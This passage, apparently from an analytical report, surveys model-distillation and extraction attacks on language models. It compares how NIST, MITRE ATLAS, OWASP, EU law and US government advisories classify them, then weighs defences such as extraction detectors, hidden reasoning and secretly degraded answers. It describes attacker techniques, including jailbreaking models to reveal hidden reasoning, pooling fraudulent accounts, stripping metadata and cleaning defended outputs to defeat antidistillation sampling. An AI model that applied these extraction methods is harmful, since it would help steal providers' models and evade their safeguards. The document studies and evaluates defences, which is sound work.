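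In their NIST report, Vassilev and colleagues allow for approximate copies but don't define them consistently. They write that exact extraction is impossible and that an attacker can instead build a "functionally equivalent" model with similar performance on the task. Jagielski and colleagues, whom they cite, used that term for a copy that gives the same output on every possible input. A distilled student model could meet the lower standard of similar performance but not the strict one. Vassilev and colleagues then add that even functional equivalence is computationally prohibitive, which makes sense only under the strict definition.

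It is also unclear whether model extraction fits NIST's definition of a privacy compromise in a generative model, which requires unauthorised access to restricted or proprietary information. A hidden reasoning trace is restricted, but an ordinary answer that any customer can buy hardly is. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes operators who tried to extract protected reasoning from the company's models without compromising a database or gaining direct access to stored conversations. This fits NIST's definition well, and the targeted information was OpenAI's rather than its users'.

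### A gap in NIST's index

NIST divides AI systems into predictive ones, which classify or score things, like the bank's fraud model, and generative ones, like Claude. Its index of attacks lists model extraction (NISTAML.031) only for predictive systems. The nine privacy entries for generative systems include stealing an operator's instructions and extracting training data, but not copying the model itself.

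The body of the document contradicts the index. The section on generative AI lists model extraction among the attacks that carry over from predictive systems and includes it in a diagram. It also describes Carlini and colleagues' attack on language models, in a passage indexed under data extraction. The omission therefore looks like an indexing mistake rather than a judgement that language models can't be copied. It could still matter, because a team that used the index to build a checklist for its chatbot would leave out model extraction.

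### Which harms fall outside NIST's privacy heading

NIST lists some attacks several times because one technique can serve different goals. Prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the developer's, appears under all four headings for generative AI, while model extraction appears only under privacy.

This makes sense for slowdowns and wrong answers, because NIST describes availability and integrity attacks on predictive systems as deliberate interference. A copier who accidentally slows down a small firm's service has therefore not carried out an availability attack. If the fraud ring uses its copy to disguise payments and then sends them to the bank, NIST lists that separately under integrity. NIST also notes that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows a model's weights can use stronger methods. That description suits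 the fraud ring better than the companies Anthropic accused.

The harm that Anthropic stresses most, people getting dangerous help from a copy that never learned to refuse, has no obvious place in NIST's scheme. NIST's misuse enablement category covers people who defeat the restrictions on an owner's system, for example with a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) or with extra training that removes refusals. Someone who uses an unrestricted copy hasn't defeated any restriction on the original. NIST could describe how the copier got the original's answers, and how a criminal removed refusals from a model with open weights, but it has no entry for a copy that lacked refusals from the start.

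The document also mostly excludes weight theft, leaving conventional attacks on the computers that run a model to older security catalogues. However, its entry for model extraction includes some attacks on hardware. In one, researchers recovered simple neural networks by measuring the electromagnetic signals from a device. Another used Rowhammer, which disturbs a computer's memory from a program running on the same machine. The entry therefore covers both a paying customer who sends queries and an intruder who has already reached the provider's hardware, although the provider would need very different evidence to detect each.

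### MITRE: a step in a longer attack

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020, last updated in July 2026) groups attack techniques under 16 "tactics", which cover an attack from start to finish. Each tactic is a goal an attacker may have at a certain stage, such as gathering information, gaining access or stealing data.

MITRE lists copying a model by querying it under two techniques. Extract AI Model belongs to exfiltration, the stage at which an attacker takes data out, and is one of several ways to take information through a model's API. Train Proxy via Replication belongs to the stage at which an attacker prepares an attack. Both involve training another model on the original's answers, but in the second case the attacker wants a model to practise attacks on. MITRE notes in its description of exfiltration that people may steal data for its value as intellectual property or to prepare later operations.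 Jagielski and Papernot called these two motives theft and reconnaissance. An analyst would file the bank's rival under the first technique and the fraud ring under the second, even if their queries were identical.

ATLAS includes techniques that don't require a break-in. One way to reach a model is to use its API, which MITRE says an attacker may do through legitimate access. Another is to use a product that contains the model, as a rival would when copying a shop's assistant through its website. MITRE's general description of exfiltration, however, is of stealing data from the victim's network, often over the hidden channel an intruder uses to control a hacked computer. This describes weight theft well, but someone copying a model from its answers doesn't need a hidden channel, because the provider sends them the answers.

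### How MITRE separates the act from the harm

ATLAS records the consequences of an attack separately from the technique. Under External Harms, it lists five kinds of damage outside the system that the attacker used:

- **Financial harm** is a loss of money or other assets through theft, fraud or pressure to pay.
- **Reputational harm** is a loss of public trust in an organisation.
- **Societal harm** reaches the general public or a vulnerable group, such as children who see vulgar content.
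- **User harm** falls on individual victims rather than on the organisation.
- **AI intellectual property theft** is economic harm to the organisation whose model or data the attacker took.

MITRE's entry for intellectual property theft explains how it harms providers. They charge for each use of their API, but someone with a stolen model can use it as much as they like without paying them. MITRE applies this reasoning both to stolen weights and to models extracted through the API. A distilled copy doesn't quite give unlimited use of the original service, though, because the student only approximates the teacher and its owner still has to pay for the computers that run it.

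This arrangement makes it easy to identify each victim and what they lost. For an ordinary distillation campaign, an analyst would record intellectual property theft and name the developer as the victim, which matches Google's view of who bears the risk. Adding harm to users or society would require further evidence. If private messages from Moonshot's customers did end up at Anthropic, as alleged, that would be a reason to add user harm. A criminal's attack on a hospital using a copied model might be a reason to add societal harm, if the copying had made the attack possible.

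MITRE also classifies copying separately from two attacks that use a service's capacity. Denial of AI Service aims to slow or stop a service. Cost Harvesting aims to run up the victim's bill, and has three forms. An attacker can send many ordinary queries, or fewer that need unusually heavy computing, such as requests for very long answers or complex reasoning. An attacker can also trick an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, into wasting money on those tools. One of MITRE's examples is an instruction to summarise the same text 1,000 times.

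A copier who asks for thousands of long reasoning traces produces traffic much like the second form, and legitimate users could suffer the same delays. Unlike an attacker who only wants to run up the provider's costs, the copier wants the answers. A provider can't see this motive in a single query, but it may be able to infer it from the subjects the queries cover. Useful training questions cover a skill systematically, and an attacker who only wants to waste money has no reason to design queries that way.

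ATLAS labels each technique by how well established it is. "Realized" means that somebody has used it in a real incident, "demonstrated" means that it has worked in a realistic test, and "feasible" means that researchers have shown it can work. Intellectual property theft is labeled "realized", while all three forms of Cost Harvesting are only "feasible". Mandiant did report bills of up to $1 million, but those thieves wanted cheap access to models, and the victims' costs were a side effect. The labels do not measure how often an attack happens or how much it costs. Since the entry for intellectual property theft includes stolen weights, its label does not establish that any developer has suffered serious loss from distillation.

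### OWASP: a service without limits

OWASP has changed how it classifies model copying. Its 2023 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models had separate entries for model theft and denial of service. Model theft included break-ins and leaks as well as copying through an API. OWASP named mostly commercial losses, such as money, reputation and competitive advantage, but it also warned that a stolen model might contain sensitive information.

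OWASP's *Unbounded Consumption* (2025) covers both denial of service and model theft. OWASP groups them because disrupting a service, draining its owner's money and cloning its model all depend on the same weakness, which is that the application allows excessive and uncontrolled use of the model. The introduction to the 2025 list describes the entry as an expansion of denial of service to cover resource management and unexpected costs. The list now treats model theft as one example of a problem that is mainly about capacity.

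The OWASP entry distinguishes two ways of copying a model. In "model extraction via API", an attacker uses carefully chosen queries to replicate part of the model or build a shadow model (also called a surrogate). In "functional model replication", the attacker uses the original model to generate training data and fine-tunes a different model on it, which is distillation. OWASP says this second method gets around traditional query-based extraction. That wording is confusing, because the attacker still has to query the original to get the training data. The attacker does not, however, have to work out anything about the original's parameters.

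OWASP identifies intellectual property as the asset at risk in both cases. It also says that extraction "undermines the integrity of the original model", but gives no reason. Copying usually leaves the original unchanged, so OWASP may be referring to adversarial examples that an attacker later develops on the copy to use against the original. If so, the later attack causes the harm, and both NIST and MITRE list that attack separately. OWASP's statement is therefore weak evidence against Google's claim about integrity.

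### Is excessive use really the weakness?

The category "unbounded consumption" describes some model copying well. A rival that asks a shop's AI assistant a million questions in a month is using more than the shop intended, and a sensible usage limit would stop it. The same limit would protect the shop's budget and its other customers, so it is reasonable to treat copying, excessive costs and harm to other customers together.

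But some models can be copied with very few queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied logistic regression models with 41 queries on average, and no commercial service could set its query limit that low. Their attack exploited the exact probabilities that the service returned. OWASP partly recognises this weakness, since it advises providers to restrict the probabilities and logit bias settings they offer and cites Carlini and colleagues' paper. This is good advice, but it concerns how much each answer reveals rather than how many answers a customer can get.

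Very large campaigns can also look moderate to the provider. Even on the busiest day of the larger Alibaba campaign, the average account sent no more requests than a programmer with a busy coding agent might, and a limit of 1,000 requests per account per day would not have stopped it. The provider struggled to recognise that the accounts belonged together.

Parts of the 2025 entry fit its new heading poorly. OWASP recommends strict controls on who can access the places where a company stores and trains its models, which help to prevent weight theft but don't affect how much customers use a service. The suggested reading includes an account of how the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked, a study of how to secure model weights, and the distilled academic model Alpaca. A list organised by weakness can sensibly put Alpaca beside a hostile campaign, because both relied on the same weakness, but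 it doesn't help a provider decide which of them to worry about.

OWASP still gives model theft its own entry in a separate 2023 list for machine learning in general, which covers systems like the bank's fraud model. A company that runs both a chatbot and a fraud model could therefore find copying under "consumption" for the chatbot and "theft" for the fraud model.

### European law and standards

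The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets security duties for providers but does not classify attackers. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures against AI-specific attacks such as poisoned training data, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and "confidentiality attacks", a term the article does not define. By NIST's reasoning, the term would include model extraction, but one of the Act's introductory paragraphs gives membership inference as an example of an attack on a trained model and doesn't mention copying.

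A narrow reading is plausible because the Act's rules for high-risk systems exist to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights. An extraction attack that revealed patients' records would clearly threaten these, but a competitor's copy of a model would not obviously do so. A regulator might therefore expect a hospital's supplier to guard against leaks of training data, yet take little interest in whether a rival had copied the supplier's model.

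Many of the models that people copy are not high-risk under the Act. The high-risk list includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. If the bank sold both a credit score and its fraud score, Article 15 would normally apply only to the credit score, although a rival could copy both in the same way.

The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, a group meant to include models such as Claude and GPT. Article 55 requires their providers to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. The accompanying introductory paragraph mentions "model theft", along with leaks, unauthorised releases and attempts to defeat safety measures. These rules address risks to the public, so European lawmakers evidently thought that stealing a powerful model could endanger people other than its owner. But the references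 to physical infrastructure and leaks suggest that they were mainly thinking of weights. The Act leaves open whether a distilled copy counts as a stolen model.

ETSI, a European standards body, deals with copying more directly in TS 104 223, a 2025 specification that sets basic security requirements for AI. Developers who offer an API must put controls on it, such as query rate limits, to make it harder to reverse engineer the model. They must also check that the model's answers don't let users work out non-public aspects of the model or its training data. This wording covers a hidden size or a secret weight, but it probably doesn't cover general programming skill, because the provider advertises and sells that.

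### The White House memo

The US government has classified distillation by the nationality of those doing it, its scale, and whether it is unauthorized or concealed, as much as by technique. Michael Kratsios set out the government's position in the April 2026 White House memo *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models* (NSTM-4). According to Fudan University, the memo accuses foreign entities based in China of a "deliberate, industrial-scale" effort to extract capabilities from American models by using proxy accounts and evading detection.

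Kratsios wrote in the memo that distillation can remove both security protocols and the guardrails that keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", Axios reported. He therefore treats the copy's political slant as part of the harm, and no security catalogue mentions that kind of loss. DeepSeek's alleged use of Claude to write "censorship-safe" replies may be an example, though DeepSeek chose that slant itself.

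The White House plans to respond to foreign distillation campaigns much as governments respond to hacking. According to the magazine Security Management, it intends to share information about the campaigns with AI companies, help them coordinate, and work with them on best practices for detecting distillation and repairing the damage. None of these steps requires a court to decide whether distillation is illegal.

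US companies may describe distillation as a national security problem partly because a case about stolen property could be hard to win, while the government can act on national security grounds without first proving an infringement. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese specialist in intellectual property compliance said US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. That is one person's explanation, and another is that US judgments are hard to enforce in China.

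### The September advisory and its four new tactics

The advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is numbered AA26-251A, according to WaterISAC, a security information service for water utilities. This places it in the same series as the US government's warnings about ransomware and state-sponsored hackers. The advisory's summary says that the Chinese companies took proprietary functions and capabilities, broke the terms of use and threatened "U.S. technological leadership", but it does not accuse them of reading other customers' data, altering those customers' answers or interrupting their service. The agencies' view of who is harmed is therefore closer to Google's than the format of their warning suggests.

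SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains how the agencies mapped the companies' behaviour to ATLAS. The mapping covers access through resellers, API use through fraudulent accounts, and jailbreaking to extract reasoning. The article takes the choice of ATLAS as a sign that the government sees distillation as hostile activity carried out in stages rather than as a business dispute.

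MITRE uses "jailbreak" for getting a model to ignore its safeguards and produce something it should withhold, including information. Tricking a model into printing its hidden reasoning trace clearly qualifies. In the agencies' example, however, DeepSeek asked models to narrate their reasoning step by step, which an honest student might also do. If the model writes a fresh explanation without revealing its hidden trace, it may not have ignored any safeguard.

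The agencies also list four tactics that ATLAS did not include. SecureWorld describes them as follows:

- **Getting round regional and subscription limits.** Companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and run them through pools of accounts. StepFun allegedly used a pool of employees' accounts and spread its sessions evenly across them.
- **Central routing.** One system handles all of a company's requests and can send them to many models and providers.
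- **Automatic removal of metadata.** The company's own infrastructure strips out details that could identify the sender.
- **Systematic cost saving.** Software chooses a route for each request partly by its price.

All four tactics serve to get access cheaply and without being noticed, and none is a new way of copying a model. Central routing and cost saving are also common in honest businesses that use several AI models, for example through a gateway such as LiteLLM, so they are poor evidence of distillation unless a provider also finds false identities, shared payment details or prompts that look like training questions. Pooled accounts and missing metadata are more suspicious, but a reseller serving ordinary programmers would produce both.

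Attacks with the same name can have different victims. Prompt injection, which is at the top of OWASP's 2025 list, can expose a user's private files. The agencies' advisory also says MiniMax used prompt injection to try to convince Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. MiniMax was both writing the prompt and using the tool, so the injection would have affected only the answers MiniMax received.

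SecureWorld points out that the agencies infer that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns, but present no direct evidence that it ordered them. This also affects the classification, because a company that breaks another company's terms to save money is a different kind of opponent from a state agency preparing an attack, even if both appear in the same series of warnings.

### What the choice of scheme changes

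The schemes differ because they serve different purposes. NIST wanted researchers to use the same words for the same goals. MITRE wanted investigators to recognise the stages of an attack, and OWASP wanted software developers to find and fix weaknesses. The US government wanted to protect American companies from foreign rivals. A scheme that suits one purpose can mislead someone who uses it for another.

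Suppose a bank's security team found that one shop's account had submitted 50,000 invented payments over 90 days. Using NIST's scheme, the team would first work out what the scores returned for those payments had revealed. If they were exact probabilities, the shop might have recovered the model's parameters, and the bank would have lost a secret. But if somebody passed the case to the bank's privacy officer because NIST's scheme uses the word "privacy", the officer might find that no cardholder's data had leaked and close the case.

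Using ATLAS, the team would look at what happened before and after the queries. It would check who opened the account and whether other accounts shared its payment details. It would also watch for disguised payments through other shops, since the customer might have been training a copy of the model to practice on. This approach is the most useful for protecting the shops because it treats the copy as a possible first step in an attack.

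A team that relied on OWASP's heading might not notice the account. Spread over 90 days, the payments would not overload the service or exceed a reasonable quota, and the bank would have earned money from each query. The US advisory would help more in spotting linked accounts, but it was written for AI companies facing large foreign laboratories, and the bank's rival might be a single firm in the same city.

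Most of the documents that name a victim of copying name the model's owner, and none says that copying alone harms the owner's other customers. They disagree more about what the owner has lost, as the table shows.

| Scheme | Where copying belongs | What it is said to damage | Whose loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | Privacy compromise | Confidentiality of the model | The model's owner, and individuals if a further leak follows |
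| MITRE | Exfiltration, or preparation for another attack | Intellectual property | The organisation, with separate entries for users and society |
| OWASP, 2025 list | Unbounded consumption | Intellectual property, and the model's "integrity" | The model's owner |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Possibly "confidentiality attacks" | Security of high-risk systems | People whose health, safety or rights depend on the system |
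| White House memo NSTM-4 | Industrial-scale extraction by foreign entities | American capabilities and the safeguards on models | US developers, and the public if copies lack safeguards |
| NSA, CISA and FBI | Hostile activity, mapped to ATLAS | Proprietary capabilities and US leadership in AI | US AI companies and the country |

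## What do defences against copying cost ordinary users?

The NSA, CISA and FBI, the US agencies that accused the Chinese companies, advise American providers to look for suspicious prompts and accounts, share information with cloud platforms and other model providers, and subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. Providers also check identities, limit what accounts can do and hide their models' reasoning. All of these defences affect some customers who copy nothing, and those whose answers are secretly altered may never find out.

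### Stricter accounts and narrower interfaces

Identity checks and usage limits make a service less available to honest people who can't easily pass the checks or who need more use than the limits allow. Anthropic responded to the February campaigns partly by tightening verification for education and research accounts. A student or an independent researcher may have more trouble proving who they are than a company with a registered address.

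Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) says that new methods have cut the data copiers collect by about 90% to 99%. 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, describes these methods in detail. API accounts opened after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation history they send to Anthropic's latest models, because copiers had been doing this to extract hidden reasoning. Honest developers also edit histories, for example to shorten a long conversation, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of them have to change their software.

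Anthropic also runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, and says it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of the time. Anthropic has charged for blocked requests since 24 September. If the error rate applies to each request, a business that sends 100,000 requests a day could pay for up to 100 that were wrongly blocked. The fees would probably matter less than the interruption, since one blocked request can stop an AI agent halfway through a task.

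Other changes have removed features that developers and researchers used. Libon and colleagues note that Claude models from Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 onwards do not accept a "prefill", an opening that the customer writes and the model continues. Prefills let copiers steer a model's output, but they also let developers force an answer into a fixed format. Providers have also restricted access to token probabilities, which researchers use to study how certain a model is.

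### Reasoning that users can't inspect

OpenAI and Anthropic show customers summaries of their models' reasoning, which makes mistakes harder to find. Suppose an accountant asks a model to calculate a client's tax, and the model uses last year's allowance. The full reasoning trace might show the outdated figure, while the summary might show only that the model applied the allowance. Outside researchers who study how models reach their conclusions lose the same evidence. Preventing copying is one reason for the summaries, but Libon and colleagues say that providers also use them to respond faster.

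Anthropic has published a measurement of how much summarising a model's reasoning hinders copying. According to 许, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while one trained on summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The summaries made the copy worse, but it could still program well. The article doesn't give the student's score before training, so we can't tell how much it learned from the summaries.

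The reported fall of 90% to 99% is also specific to reasoning. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that copiers now extract "10 to 100 times" fewer reasoning tokens. They may still collect plenty of ordinary answers. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a copier who has found a new method would not appear in the figures.

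### What monitoring looks at

To find copiers, a provider has to examine everyone's traffic. Paganini (2026), in *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models*, lists some of the signs of copying in the agencies' advisory, including activity around the clock and use of one account from several internet addresses. Paganini warns that a company whose developers share accounts and use them heavily could trigger the same alerts.

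Some detectors also analyse what customers write. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, test one that judges 1,500 queries at a time, because a single query from a copier usually looks normal. The detector converts each query into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then compares the batch with samples of past queries from honest users:

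D = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within the normal sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If the batch is ordinary traffic, all three averages are about the same, say 0.3, and D is 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0. A batch of very similar chemistry questions might have an average similarity of 0.8 within itself and 0.2 with normal traffic, so D would be 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.7. The detector raises an alarm when D exceeds a threshold, which the provider sets by comparing samples of normal traffic with each other.

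Comparing queries to detect copying reduces users' privacy, even though the provider already receives every query. The provider must analyse queries for a purpose unrelated to answering them, and keep past queries for comparison. It could delete the text and store only numerical representations of the queries, but these still reveal what the queries were about.

Sharing information between companies would spread this knowledge further. The agencies want providers, cloud platforms and API aggregators to correlate activity so that copiers can't hide by splitting up their requests. SecureWorld points out that competing laboratories have no established way to do this, and that the agencies don't specify who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have. If one provider wrongly flagged a customer, other services could come to suspect that customer too.

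### Most flagged accounts could be honest

When fraud is rare, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than fraudulent ones. Anthropic reported 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February. If a provider had that many among 10 million accounts, a detector that caught 99% of fraudulent accounts and wrongly flagged 1% of honest ones would flag 23,760 fraudulent accounts and 99,760 honest ones. The 10 million total and the detector's rates are invented for illustration.

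The detector flags 23,760 of the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 99,800 (1%) of the 9,976,000 honest ones. About four in five flagged accounts are honest because honest accounts outnumber fraudulent ones by more than 400 to 1.

More evidence can change this result. If the provider had a second, equally accurate test whose mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, it could act only against accounts that failed both tests. Only about 1,000 honest accounts would fail both, and the provider would still catch 98% of the fraudulent ones.

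A detector can also pool evidence by judging many queries together. In tests, Liu, Guo and Dong's detector caught every batch that came entirely from a copier and wrongly flagged 0.3% of honest batches. Six older methods they adapted to the same task wrongly flagged 7% to 17%. The table applies the new detector's rates to the imaginary provider. The last row assumes only one honest account in ten sends the 1,500 queries needed for a judgement, while every fraudulent account does.

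| Test | Honest accounts flagged | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test with 1% false alarms | 99,760 | 23,760 | 81% |
| Two unrelated tests, both failed | 998 | 23,522 | 4% |
| Traffic detector, all accounts | 29,928 | 24,000 | 55% |
| Traffic detector, only accounts with 1,500 queries | 2,993 | 24,000 | 11% |

The last row is much better for honest users as a group, but all 2,993 accounts that the provider would wrongly flag belong to heavy users. Many would be businesses that depend on the service.

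The 0.3% rate may also be too optimistic for individual customers. The researchers drew their honest test batches from the same collections of queries they used to define normal traffic. A law firm asks mostly legal questions, so its traffic differs from the average customer's even though it copies nothing. Checking the firm again next month wouldn't help much, because it would still be asking legal questions. The second row of the table depends on avoiding such repeated mistakes, for instance by combining query content with evidence about payments.

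Copiers can also spread their queries over many accounts. The detector can examine queries from several accounts as one batch. It caught 93.7% of batches in which 10% of the queries came from a copier, but only 59% when the share was 5%. At 5%, a batch contains 75 queries from the copier and 1,425 from honest customers. An alarm doesn't identify which queries are the copier's, so the provider has to investigate everyone in the batch or risk punishing the wrong people.

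### Changing answers without telling the customer

The agencies recommend that providers change the answers they give suspected copiers without telling them. According to SecureWorld, providers could give shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, or a different style of writing. They would tell AI safety researchers and outside evaluators about the change but not customers, because a copier who knew about it could look for a way round it. A customer suspected by mistake is therefore less likely to notice that anything is wrong and complain than one who is blocked.

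The advisory's summary applies this to "suspected malicious distillation attempts". Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, describes a stricter condition, under which providers would alter only responses to "high-confidence" malicious requests. If a provider altered answers for every account that failed the first test in the table, it would affect about 99,800 honest customers. If it used a threshold strict enough that 95% of the accounts it acted against were fraudulent, it would affect about 1,260 honest customers, even if it caught all 24,000 copiers.

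Google said in its February report that its real-time defences can degrade student models. They could do this by changing answers or by hiding the reasoning that student models learn from. Anthropic said the same month that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's answers less useful for illicit distillation without making the service worse for legitimate customers.

Libon and colleagues describe two defences found in leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code. One summarises the reasoning Claude writes between uses of software tools. The other silently adds descriptions of made-up tools to the model's instructions, presumably so that a student model trained on the recorded sessions would learn to use tools that don't exist.

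Secretly giving an honest customer worse answers harms the integrity of the service, which in NIST's definition includes authenticity. A customer who pays for a provider's best model and gets deliberately shallow reasoning under that model's name isn't getting what the provider advertised. The provider could reply that it owns the model and can decide how it answers, so the change isn't "improper". That argument is reasonable for a change of style, or for a customer who has broken the terms of service, but it is much weaker when an honest customer relies on the answer to check a contract or a drug dose.

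The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) objects that any customer a provider wrongly suspects would get poorer answers and couldn't find out. A customer who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model made an ordinary mistake or the provider altered the answer on purpose. SecureWorld adds that any heavy user might reasonably wonder whether the recommendation applies to them, now that the agencies have published it.

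### Who could notice the change?

An ordinary customer would need a large experiment to find out whether a provider's defences had made the model's answers worse. Suppose the model normally answers 90% of the customer's questions correctly, and the defences reduce this to 88%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the customer would need to ask about 3,800 questions through the suspect account and another 3,800 through an account known to be unaffected. Sending thousands of test questions would also make the customer look more like someone trying to copy the model.

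Large copiers are better placed than ordinary customers to detect degraded answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI say the Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks" for detecting countermeasures. They can compare answers across many accounts and stop using any account that gives degraded ones. Honest customers may therefore take longer to notice the degradation than the copiers it targets.

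A researcher testing a model's reasoning may send thousands of similar questions on a narrow subject and ask for detailed working, as copiers do. If the provider quietly degraded the answers, the researcher might publish a score that was too low and mislead readers.

The agencies' exception would protect evaluators the provider knows about. But a doctoral student without a formal relationship with the provider might not be on the list, and registering would tell the provider who is testing its model. Evaluators who are guaranteed normal answers would also be testing a different service from the one flagged customers receive, so their results couldn't show whether those customers were treated fairly.

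### Do altered answers stop copiers?

These costs might be acceptable if altered answers made copies much worse. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) tested nine ways of altering a model's answers. The teacher was a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained as an assistant. Jiang collected the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts about maths, programming and general tasks, then trained nine students on differently altered versions of those answers and a tenth on the originals.

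The study uses one measure for the copier and another for the honest user:

DE = (student's score with the defence) / (student's score without it)

DC = 1 − (teacher's score with the defence) / (teacher's score without it)

DE is 1 if the defence has no effect on the copy, and DC is 0 if it has no effect on the answers users receive. A good defence therefore scores low on both.

Three of the defences had another model paraphrase the answers, lightly or heavily. The student trained on the most heavily paraphrased answers scored 69.4% on MATH-500, slightly above the 67.8% of the student trained on unaltered answers. Three more defences replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the answers with plausible but wrong ones. Even at 30%, the student was hardly worse at maths and programming, although its conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10. Two defences cut off long answers, which also made little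 difference.

Of the nine defences, only removing the reasoning and leaving the bare answer had a large effect. It cut the student's maths score to 31.4%, a DE of 0.46, but did not make its programming worse. The maths result was the only one of 27 (nine defences on three tests) with a DE below 0.93.

The results are discouraging for the methods the agencies suggest. Paraphrasing, which is similar to their changes of style, did not weaken the student model. Shallower reasoning is closer to the one defence that worked, but it is also the change that would hurt customers most, because a pupil who asks how to solve an equation needs the working as much as the copier does.

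Deliberately wrong answers, which go further than the agencies' examples, offer the worst trade-off between protection and harm to users. If a provider replaces 30% of its correct maths answers with wrong ones, honest users lose those correct answers (DC for maths is 0.30), while the copier loses almost nothing (DE stays close to 1).

However, Jiang's experiments may underestimate the defences. The ten students did not include the original Qwen assistant without further training, so the results don't show how much a student could gain from the teacher's answers. If the assistant could already solve most of the problems, there was little to gain, and altering the answers could not have reduced that gain by much. Jiang also warns that a student from a different model family might respond differently.

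On the other hand, the copier in these experiments was unusually passive, asking each question once and training on whatever came back. A real copier could ask several times and keep the most common answer, or run the programs it received and discard those that failed.

### A defence that looked better than it was

Libon and colleagues argue that researchers commonly test defences against copying only against passive copiers. Their case study is antidistillation sampling, which changes how a model chooses its next token. The provider uses a small stand-in for the copier's model to estimate which tokens would most harm the copy's training, and makes its own model more likely to choose them. A setting controls how strongly the model favours these tokens.

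The method cuts the student's accuracy by about 40% and the teacher's by about 20% at strengths that leave the teacher reasonably useful. A teacher that used to solve 90 of 100 school maths problems might then solve about 70. That is a large loss, even if the copier's is larger, and it would be unacceptable for a provider to impose it on every customer.

The researchers repeated the original test with the same models and 5,231 maths problems, but gave the copier some ordinary advantages. They noticed that the altered answers often contained repetitive passages, which a simple program could find and delete. Training on the cleaned answers raised the student's accuracy significantly above its level in the original test. Cleaning the answers required no extra queries or knowledge of how the defence worked.

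Libon and colleagues also considered copiers who can ask the same question again or write the start of the model's answer themselves, known as a prefill. Small changes like these reversed the conclusion about whether the defence worked. They therefore want anyone who proposes a defence to state what kind of copier it is meant to stop. Otherwise, they warn, companies and governments may rely on protection that a slightly more capable copier could defeat. Honest users would then have to put up with the defence's drawbacks even though it protected nobody.

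In their October benchmark, Liu and colleagues tested ten defences, including antidistillation sampling, and found that a defence's effectiveness varied from one attack to another. For defences that alter answers, they measured how well the student performed and how closely it resembled the teacher. Both measurements concern the effect on the copier, and the benchmark does not combine them with a measure of how much the alterations would harm an honest reader.

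### Giving different accounts the same luck

One new defence treats every account the same, so the provider does not have to decide whom to suspect. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and alters only the random numbers used to choose between possible answers.

Language models usually have some randomness, so asking the same question twice can produce two different answers. Normally the provider draws new random numbers for each request. With this defence, the provider groups questions by meaning, counts how often each account has asked a question in each group, and computes the random numbers from the group, the count and a secret key.

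Suppose three accounts each ask a model twice to name a prime number. Without the defence, the six answers might all be different. With it, all three accounts might get 7 the first time and 13 the second. A user with one account sees 7 and then 13, which is as random a sequence as before. A copier who controls all three accounts pays for six answers but gets only two different ones.

Diao and colleagues call the defence lossless because each answer has the same probability as it would without the defence, and one account's successive answers remain independent. An honest user with a single account therefore shouldn't notice a difference, however many questions they ask.

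The copier's loss comes from having fewer independent examples. In the simplest version, which ignores differences between questions, K accounts that each collect T answers have KT answers but only T different ones. The gap between a student's performance on its training examples and on new ones is normally proportional to 1/√(KT). With the defence, it is proportional to 1/√T, which makes it √K times as large, or ten times as large for a copier with 100 accounts. In the full version, the effect depends on how many different kinds of question the copier's task involves.

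The researchers tested image generation with requests divided among 50 accounts. For language, they used a very large Qwen model as the teacher and three smaller models as students. The students became worse at generating images, solving maths problems and writing code, while individual users still received high-quality samples.

The guarantee applies to one account at a time, so it doesn't cover honest groups whose members use separate accounts. Ten employees who each ask for a product name, hoping for different ideas, might all get the same one, as might a thousand pupils who ask for a story idea. Diao and colleagues acknowledge that the simplest version limits diversity, and suggest combining shared randomness with randomness unique to each account. That would give honest groups more variety, but it would also give the copier more independent examples.

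The defence should also be less effective against a copier who asks a wide range of questions, or questions with only one sensible answer. It can't make a correct proof useless for training. But it shows that a defence need not give anyone a worse answer or require the provider to guess which users are honest.

### Proof after the copying

Watermarking helps a provider detect copying, but doesn't prevent it. The provider leaves a statistical pattern in its model's text and later looks for it in the text of a suspected copy. For example, a secret key might split the vocabulary into two halves at each step, with the model slightly favouring one half. In ordinary text, about 500 of every 1,000 words would come from the favoured half, give or take 16, so a count of 600 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

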